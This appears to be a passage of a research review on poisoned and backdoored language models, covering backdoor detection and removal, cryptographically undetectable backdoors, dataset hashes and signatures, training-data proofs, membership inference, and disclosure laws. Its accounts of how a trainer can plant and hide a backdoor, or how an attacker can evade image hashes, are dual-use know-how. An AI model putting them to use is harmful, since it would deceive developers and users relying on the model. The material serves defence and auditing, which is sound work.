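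Comparing two models can also reveal a backdoor. Some systems save time by having a small model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats an unusually low acceptance rate as a sign that a backdoor has changed the large model's answer. In the main tests, at most 0.3% of requests containing the trigger looked normal because the backdoor had failed to activate. Most false alarms came from ordinary requests with short answers. The method may miss a backdoor that the small model has also learned, which is a real possibility when both models trained on the same web crawl.

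### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors but leaves others mostly intact, as the experiments on poisoned agents showed. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes one study in which such training worked well, but warns that it doesn't always protect a model. Latent adversarial training, a more specialised method, disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, a targeted version improved backdoor removal even when the developer didn't know the trigger.

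Developers cannot easily confirm that any of these methods has worked. A developer who does not know the trigger may get the same test results whether or not the backdoor is still there. The most reliable remedy is to remove the poisoned documents and train the model again, but the developer has to find those documents first.

### Tracing behaviour to training documents

Searching the training data works best when the bad behaviour includes distinctive text. All the documents that Hu and colleagues planted gave the same web address for the harmful download, so after a single incident a search for that address could find nearly all of them. Searching wouldn't help much with a planted preference for Boeing, because the name appears mostly in ordinary articles.

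Influence functions can, in principle, find relevant documents that share no wording with the answer. They estimate how the loss on an answer a would change if a training document z had slightly more weight. The change is approximately proportional to

−gₐᵀH⁻¹g_z

where gₐ and g_z are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the document, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves. A negative result means that the document made the answer more likely.

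Like the theory of general damage, the formula makes the doubtful assumption that training reached a minimum of the loss. H also has far too many entries to compute exactly for a large model, so researchers have to approximate it. If 250 documents together caused the behaviour, each may have only a small effect that is hard to distinguish from the effects of clean documents on the same subject.

### Undetectable backdoors

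Some backdoors are provably impossible to detect in practice, under standard assumptions from cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that trains a classifier for a customer and secretly keeps a way to change its answers. Their theorems cover two levels of access:

- If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), the company can plant a backdoor in any classifier that a customer who can only query it can't detect. No efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ.
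- If certain lattice problems are hard, as much of modern cryptography assumes, the company can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from a customer with the weights and training data. The proof covers a method called Random Fourier Features, which trains only the output layer of a network with one hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple type of network under a different assumption.

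To plant the backdoor that resists detection by queries, the company adds a digital signature check to the model. Part of each input serves as the signature, and a valid signature changes the answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. To plant the backdoor that resists inspection of the weights, the company trains honestly on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer. The theorem doesn't show that this would work in a deep network, where training also changes the hidden layers.

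Further training on clean data might not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under further gradient descent. The same methods can produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has an adversarial version close to it.

These theorems cover a malicious trainer, who can add a signature check or choose the random numbers. Someone who only posts web pages can do neither, because the developer runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues also suspect, but don't prove, that poisoned data would leave detectable traces.

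Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by repeating the training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

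Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacked models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret key that covered the whole list, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

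However, Kaneko's result is about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor, and it assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. In one test, Kaneko tried to find such examples with a trigger search. This worked when the trigger consisted of a few strings, but mostly failed when the input had to contain ten at once. The search also required knowing the harmful output in advance, which a developer checking an unfamiliar model usually wouldn't.

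## Provenance records, and what outsiders can establish about training data

A provenance record can show that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded it and, if the record is signed, who vouched for it. With much more effort, a developer can also prove that a model trained on the file. Neither shows that the file was safe to train on. Outsiders who get no help from the developer have to rely on statistical tests, which can often detect that a model trained on part of a collection but can identify few of the individual pretraining documents. Recent disclosure laws mostly serve copyright holders, and the summaries they require would be of little use to an auditor looking for poisoned data.

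### Four claims about one photograph

Take a photograph of a dog in an index dataset. A record might support any of four claims about it:

1. The file is the same as when the dataset's maker listed it.
2. It came from the photographer or website named in the record.
3. A particular model trained on it.
4. Training on it does no harm.

Accurate provenance records don't rule out poisoning. Suppose a photographer alters the pixels in a picture of a dog before publishing it, so that a model would represent the dog as a cat. The file hasn't changed since publication, the photographer's signature is genuine, and the developer can prove that the model trained on it.

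Better provenance records can't establish whether a file is harmful, because that depends on the file's contents and the other files in the training data, not on its history. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor meant to make models produce gibberish failed with 100 planted documents and worked with 250, so the effect of any one document depended on how many others there were. Provenance records can still reduce the risk by helping to limit who can plant material, and they make cleanup easier once someone has identified the source of the poisoning.

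A record of an image's web address also doesn't show whether the image has changed, because the address stays the same if someone buys the expired domain and replaces the picture.

### Hashes and signatures

Cryptographic hashes are the standard protection against swapped images. The dataset's maker computes a hash of each image and publishes it next to the image's address. A developer who later downloads the image recomputes the hash and discards the file if the two hashes differ. With a function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash, so a new owner of the domain can't substitute another picture without the developer noticing.

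The developer has to check the hashes, though. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already came with published hashes when Carlini and colleagues studied them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one could verify the hashes, and for PubFig the user had to run a separate program to do it.

Checking hashes also excludes a lot of data, because resizing or recompressing a picture changes its hash too. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of the CC3M dataset with a fresh download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A developer who kept only exact matches would therefore lose more than 60% of the images still online, probably almost all of them harmless.

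Perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate small changes to an image, but Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence because an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. A clean-label attack may not need that step, because it changes pixels only slightly.

A hash doesn't show who computed it, so someone who breaks into a dataset's website could replace the files and the hashes together. Digital signatures make this harder. The dataset's maker signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the change. It also recommends a signed log that lets people add entries but not remove them, so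 that nobody can secretly rewrite the dataset's history.

A dishonest maker could still sign different lists for different users. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log, like the ones that record website certificates, so users can check that they all received the same list. These measures don't help with material that was already bad when someone first hashed it, such as a malicious edit in a Wikipedia snapshot.

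Content credentials are signed information that a camera or editing program attaches to a single media file, recording who made it and how they changed it. The NSA guidance recommends credentials for tracking media, but it also quotes a warning that this information doesn't establish whether the content is "true". An attacker could sign a poisoned photograph with a genuine identity. The signature would help an investigator afterwards, but a filter that trusted every signed picture would let the photograph through. Rejecting all unsigned pictures would discard nearly every image on the web, because few have credentials.

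### Documentation and licences

Most datasets come with a written description at best. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset have a standard document covering why its makers built it, what it contains, and how they collected and cleaned it. A good datasheet can help an auditor decide where to look, but it describes the collection as a whole, and the dataset's makers can only write down what they know.

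The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, tested how reliable such records are by tracing the sources and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly ones used for fine-tuning (Longpre et al., 2023). On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and more than half of the listed ones were wrong. One common cause is repackaging, in which someone combines several datasets and uploads the result without the original terms.

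The finding matters for security, even though a wrong licence doesn't make a dataset dangerous. A licence is one of the easier facts to record, and people have a legal reason to get it right. If licences often disappear when people copy datasets, information about who wrote each example probably does too.

### Following each record through the pipeline

Curation destroys much of the information an investigator would want. Software turns pages into tokens and packs them into large binary files, which usually don't record where each piece came from. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool that keeps this connection. It stores a hash of each training record and links the record to its source file and the file to its authors. A second index does the same for stretches of tokens in the packed files. If an author turns out to be malicious, the developer can list every record linked to that person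 without searching the text or querying the model.

Xue tested the tool on 219,555 Chinese Wikipedia pages with 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 pages, one contributor had worked on 99. A developer who knew only that this person had contributed to the sample would have to discard all of it to remove their work, about 101 times as many pages as necessary. Tracking slowed one common data-processing framework by 1.3% to 4.0% and another by 2.1% to 19.0%. On source code from the Linux kernel, the second framework ran up to 41.2% slower.

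These overheads seem acceptable for a developer who really wants the records. The information is coarser than "record-level" suggests, because each record was a whole page and the tool linked it to everyone who had edited that page. An automated account, InternetArchiveBot, was therefore linked to 79.5% of the sample. If an attacker added one false sentence to a long article, the tool could find the article but not the sentence.

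Xue lists several limitations. Developers can't add the tracking to a dataset they have already built, the only ready-made parser is for Wikipedia's format, and the tool records only the original source and the final output, not the steps between them. It also copies the authorship the source reports without checking it, so it repeats any false names.

The way the tool handles edited files could also be a security problem. When someone edits a tracked file, its hashes no longer match, so the tool looks for old records with a similar meaning and gives the edited text the same sources. Together with exact matching, this recovered 96% to 98% of the links in tests with random edits. But a malicious edit that changed a single fact would also closely resemble the original, so the tool could credit it to a trustworthy author. Developers who use the records for security should probably turn off matching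 by meaning.

Finding the right records also doesn't remove what a model learned from them. Xue fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on questions and answers from the Wikipedia pages, then tried to make it forget three contributors' material. After the method that caused the most forgetting, the model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the answers from partial prompts. These were single runs, and the method may have needed better settings. Still, the results suggest that a developer with a perfect list of poisoned records might have to retrain.

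### Proving what a model trained on

A developer could keep detailed records of one dataset and train on another. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose a "proof of training data" to address this. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of saved versions of the model. The verifier can rerun selected parts of the training and check that they lead from one saved version to the next. Models temporarily fit recent examples unusually well, so the verifier can also test a saved version on the documents the developer claims to have used just before saving it. The model should predict those documents better than it otherwise would.

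The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the largest model in the gibberish experiment. Repeating only some of the training takes less computation, but a verifier that repeats a random 10% of segments has a 90% chance of missing poison that a developer secretly added to a single segment. The test for recent examples is better at showing that declared data was used than at revealing a small undeclared addition. The verifier also has to see the data, which many developers would refuse to allow.

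Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that last problem, because they convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply them to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. Their protocol has three main steps:

1. The trainer hashes every example, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Publishing that hash, called the root, fixes the whole dataset without revealing it. To show that one example belongs to a set of five billion, the trainer needs only 33 other hashes, or about one kilobyte.
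2. For each training step, the trainer proves that the examples came from the fixed dataset and that the update followed the declared settings.
3. Software combines the proofs for all the steps into one.

Proving one training step took 16.8 seconds with small added matrices and 31.2 seconds with matrices twice as large, on a server with several GPUs. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours with the smaller matrices. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop. The fine-tuned model's perplexity was 2% to 3% higher than without proofs, because the proof system requires rounded arithmetic.

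Akgül and colleagues report these figures by the size of the added matrices and the length of the text, not by the size of the frozen model, so it is hard to tell how demanding the method would be for a leading commercial model. The figures also need independent confirmation. With the stated batch size of 64, one pass through the 200,000 examples in the main dataset takes about 3,100 steps, but they describe a pass as 10,000 steps. They don't claim the method is ready for full fine-tuning, and pretraining would be far more demanding still.

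Even a perfect proof would cover only how the trainer used the data. In one demonstration, the trainer proved that no more than 5% of the examples in each pass had the label "medical", but not that the labels were right. If the fixed dataset contains 250 poisoned examples, the trainer can honestly prove that the model trained on them correctly. The proof also starts from an existing model, which may already contain a backdoor from pretraining.

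These proofs mainly protect customers and regulators from a dishonest developer, but in most of the poisoning attacks on web data, the attacker deceives an honest developer.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Without the developer's records, an outsider can query the finished model and look for signs that it trained on a particular document. The most common sign is that the model predicts the document unusually well. It is hard to decide what counts as unusual, because models also predict clichés and simple prose well in documents they never trained on.

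Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, treat the question as a hypothesis test. The default assumption is that the model didn't train on the document. The auditor computes a score for it, with higher values suggesting membership, and computes the same score for n comparable documents that were certainly not in the training set. The p-value is

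p = (1 + number of comparison documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If exactly one of 99 comparison documents scores at least as high as the document in question, p is 2/100, or 0.02. An auditor who reports a document as training data only when p is at most 0.01 will wrongly report at most 1% of the documents that weren't used.

A long document may contain only one or two passages that the model memorised. Niu and colleagues therefore divide it into J pieces, compute a p-value for each piece, and combine them as

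T = (1/J) · [cot(πp₁) + cot(πp₂) + … + cot(πp_J)]

The cotangent becomes very large when p is close to zero. Suppose one of eight pieces has a p-value of 0.001 and the other seven have 0.5. A plain average gives 0.44, which looks ordinary. The formula gives a T of about 40, which would correspond to a p-value of about 0.008 if the pieces were independent. Pieces of the same document are rarely independent, so the auditor compares T with the scores of whole documents that weren't used.

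### Old and new documents

The false-positive rate is correct only if the comparison documents resemble the suspected documents that weren't used in training in every way that affects the score. Many early tests didn't meet this condition. Shi and colleagues (2024) used old Wikipedia articles as likely training data and articles about events from 2023 onwards as text the models couldn't have trained on. A model may predict a 2023 article less accurately than an older one because the newer article mentions new names and events, even if the model trained on neither. A test can then score well by telling old text from new.

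Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a document was in a model's training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das and colleagues (2024) sorted the documents in several benchmarks for these attacks using simple clues like dates and word choice. They did better than the published attacks without querying any model. Duan and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on members and non-members from the same source and found that most barely beat guessing.

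Niu and colleagues also use a date-based benchmark in a supplementary test on books, treating 105 classic books from 2021 or earlier as training data and 60 books from 2023 as unused. Their test on scientific papers is much fairer because the papers come from a public training set whose makers had held some of them back. On these papers, perplexity alone gave an AUROC of 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

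Their full method did better, as the table shows. The last two columns give the share of training documents it correctly identified when it wrongly flagged 1% or 5% of the documents not used in training.

| Documents | Training stage | AUROC | Found at 1% | Found at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 0.76 | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 0.85 | 15.2% | 39.0% |
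| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.97 | 53.5% | 82.1% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that the signals are weaker for pretraining than for post-training. The AUROC values support this, but at a 1% false-positive rate the method did no better on the synthetic text than on the papers. The three tests also used different models and kinds of text. Repetition is a plausible reason for the overall difference, since fine-tuning may use the same document several times.

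The improvement on scientific papers from 0.53 to 0.76 deserves some caution, because the method could be picking up an accidental difference between members and non-members. It learns how to combine several signals by training on documents whose membership is already known. A simple check would be to test how well a classifier can separate the two groups using only the text.

An outsider may also struggle to meet the method's requirements. It needs the probability the model gives each token of a chosen text, which many commercial services don't provide, and some documents known to be in or out of the training data, possibly from the developer. If the comparison documents differ from the unused target documents, the false-positive rate can rise. In the medical test, adding more long answers to the comparison set pushed the share of false accusations above the intended 10% in one setting.

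### One document or a whole collection

Even when a test has a low false-positive rate, many of the papers it flags may not have been in the training data. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 papers and the model trained on 100 of them. At the rates in the table, the test correctly flags about 16 papers and wrongly flags 9, so more than a third of the flagged papers are false positives. Niu and colleagues use a stricter procedure that keeps the expected share of false positives among flagged papers below 10%. In the pretraining test, it found only 11% to 13% of the papers even when the model had trained on all of them.

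It is much easier to tell whether the model trained on any part of the collection, because weak signals from many documents add up. When half the papers were training data, the test detected a difference in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. The stricter procedure identified fewer than 10% of the training papers. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer used its archive but not know which papers were used. But the test only detects that the collection's scores differ from the comparison set's, which could also happen because the two sets differ in subject or date.

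*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to test whether a classifier was trained on a particular whole dataset, using the classifier's weights. Datasets often contain accidental links between words and labels. In a collection of emotional texts, for example, a certain word might appear mostly in angry messages. The researchers measure such links in the suspect model and in a model trained only on the target dataset, then check how closely the two patterns correlate. On average, this worked better than four existing methods across tests on emotions, medical text and the native languages of people writing in English.

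The method needs the weights, a copy of the target dataset and a fixed set of labels, so it doesn't transfer directly to a language model trained on web text. The comparison may also be flawed. The researchers set a word's value to zero if the word isn't on a given model's keyword list. If that list comes from the model's own training data, the pattern of zeros already contains information about which datasets the model trained on.

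Authors who want stronger evidence that a model was trained on their work can prepare for it before they publish. Jie Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary membership tests can't prove that a model was trained on a document, because nobody can observe how the same model would have behaved without it. They suggest adding a random element to the text. For example, an author could write 1,000 equally odd sentences, publish one chosen at random and keep the rest private. If the model wasn't trained on the published sentence, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it would assign that sentence the highest probability of them all. This method also plants text in a training set, though on a small and harmless scale, and curation might remove the sentence.

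A security auditor can use these tests only to check specific data that already looks suspicious. The tests might show that a model trained on a known propaganda article, but an auditor can't use them to search for poisoned data that nobody has identified.

### What disclosure rules require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Companies use the European Commission's template to name large public datasets and describe licensed, user and synthetic data. For crawled data, they must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected, though smaller companies may list fewer.

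Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also describe any cleaning or other processing.

Collection dates could help a security auditor rule out later material, as DFRLab did when it ruled out most of the Pravda network's articles as training data for Llama 3.1. The list of domains is less useful. An expired domain that an attacker buys, with a few hundred pictures on it, would probably be among the 90% that a company doesn't have to list. If the attacker posts comments on a large news site, the site may be listed, but so would thousands of harmless ones. Neither law requires hashes, a list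 of individual pages or the results of any search for poisoned data.

The NSA guidance is much closer to what an auditor would want, but it is voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency's announcement, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages organisations to review it. The guidance advises customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". A developer could honestly sign such a certificate for a model with a new, undiscovered backdoor. The guidance also advises using only authoritative sources where possible, which suits a company's internal system better than a model trained on billions of web pages.

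Developers vary widely in what they publish voluntarily. With a fully open release like Olmo 3, an auditor can search the training data for a suspicious phrase and see which filters it passed. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so an auditor can test them but can't trace strange behaviour back to a document. With closed models, an auditor can't run some of those tests either.

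### Trade secrets and security

Developers object to disclosing their training data because, they say, their choice of data is one of their main advantages. Two companies can start from the same crawl and get very different models, depending on how they filter and mix it. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. A detailed list would also help copyright holders sue developers, which gives them another reason not to publish one.

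The trade-secret argument is strong against publishing the full recipe but weaker against naming the main sources, since many developers use Common Crawl and competitors already know that. A developer can also commit to its data without revealing any document, by publishing the root hash of the finished training set before releasing a model. An investigator who is later given a cleaned-up version can then detect the change. Hashing takes almost no compute compared with training.

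Disclosure can help attackers, so the security argument for secrecy is realistic. Carlini and colleagues' attack relied on public lists of addresses, and Graf and colleagues' attacker could use public filters. But secrecy protects mainly against attacks that need this information. An attacker who spreads text across ordinary websites can expect Common Crawl to save some of it, and can practise on any open set of filters. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding poison already in the training data.

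Confidential access would answer much of both objections. An independent auditor could search the data and inspect the filters on the developer's own computers, then publish findings without releasing the documents. The public would still have to trust that the developer had given the auditor the data it actually used. Proofs of training data could eventually help verify this, but nobody has yet demonstrated them for the pretraining of a leading commercial model.
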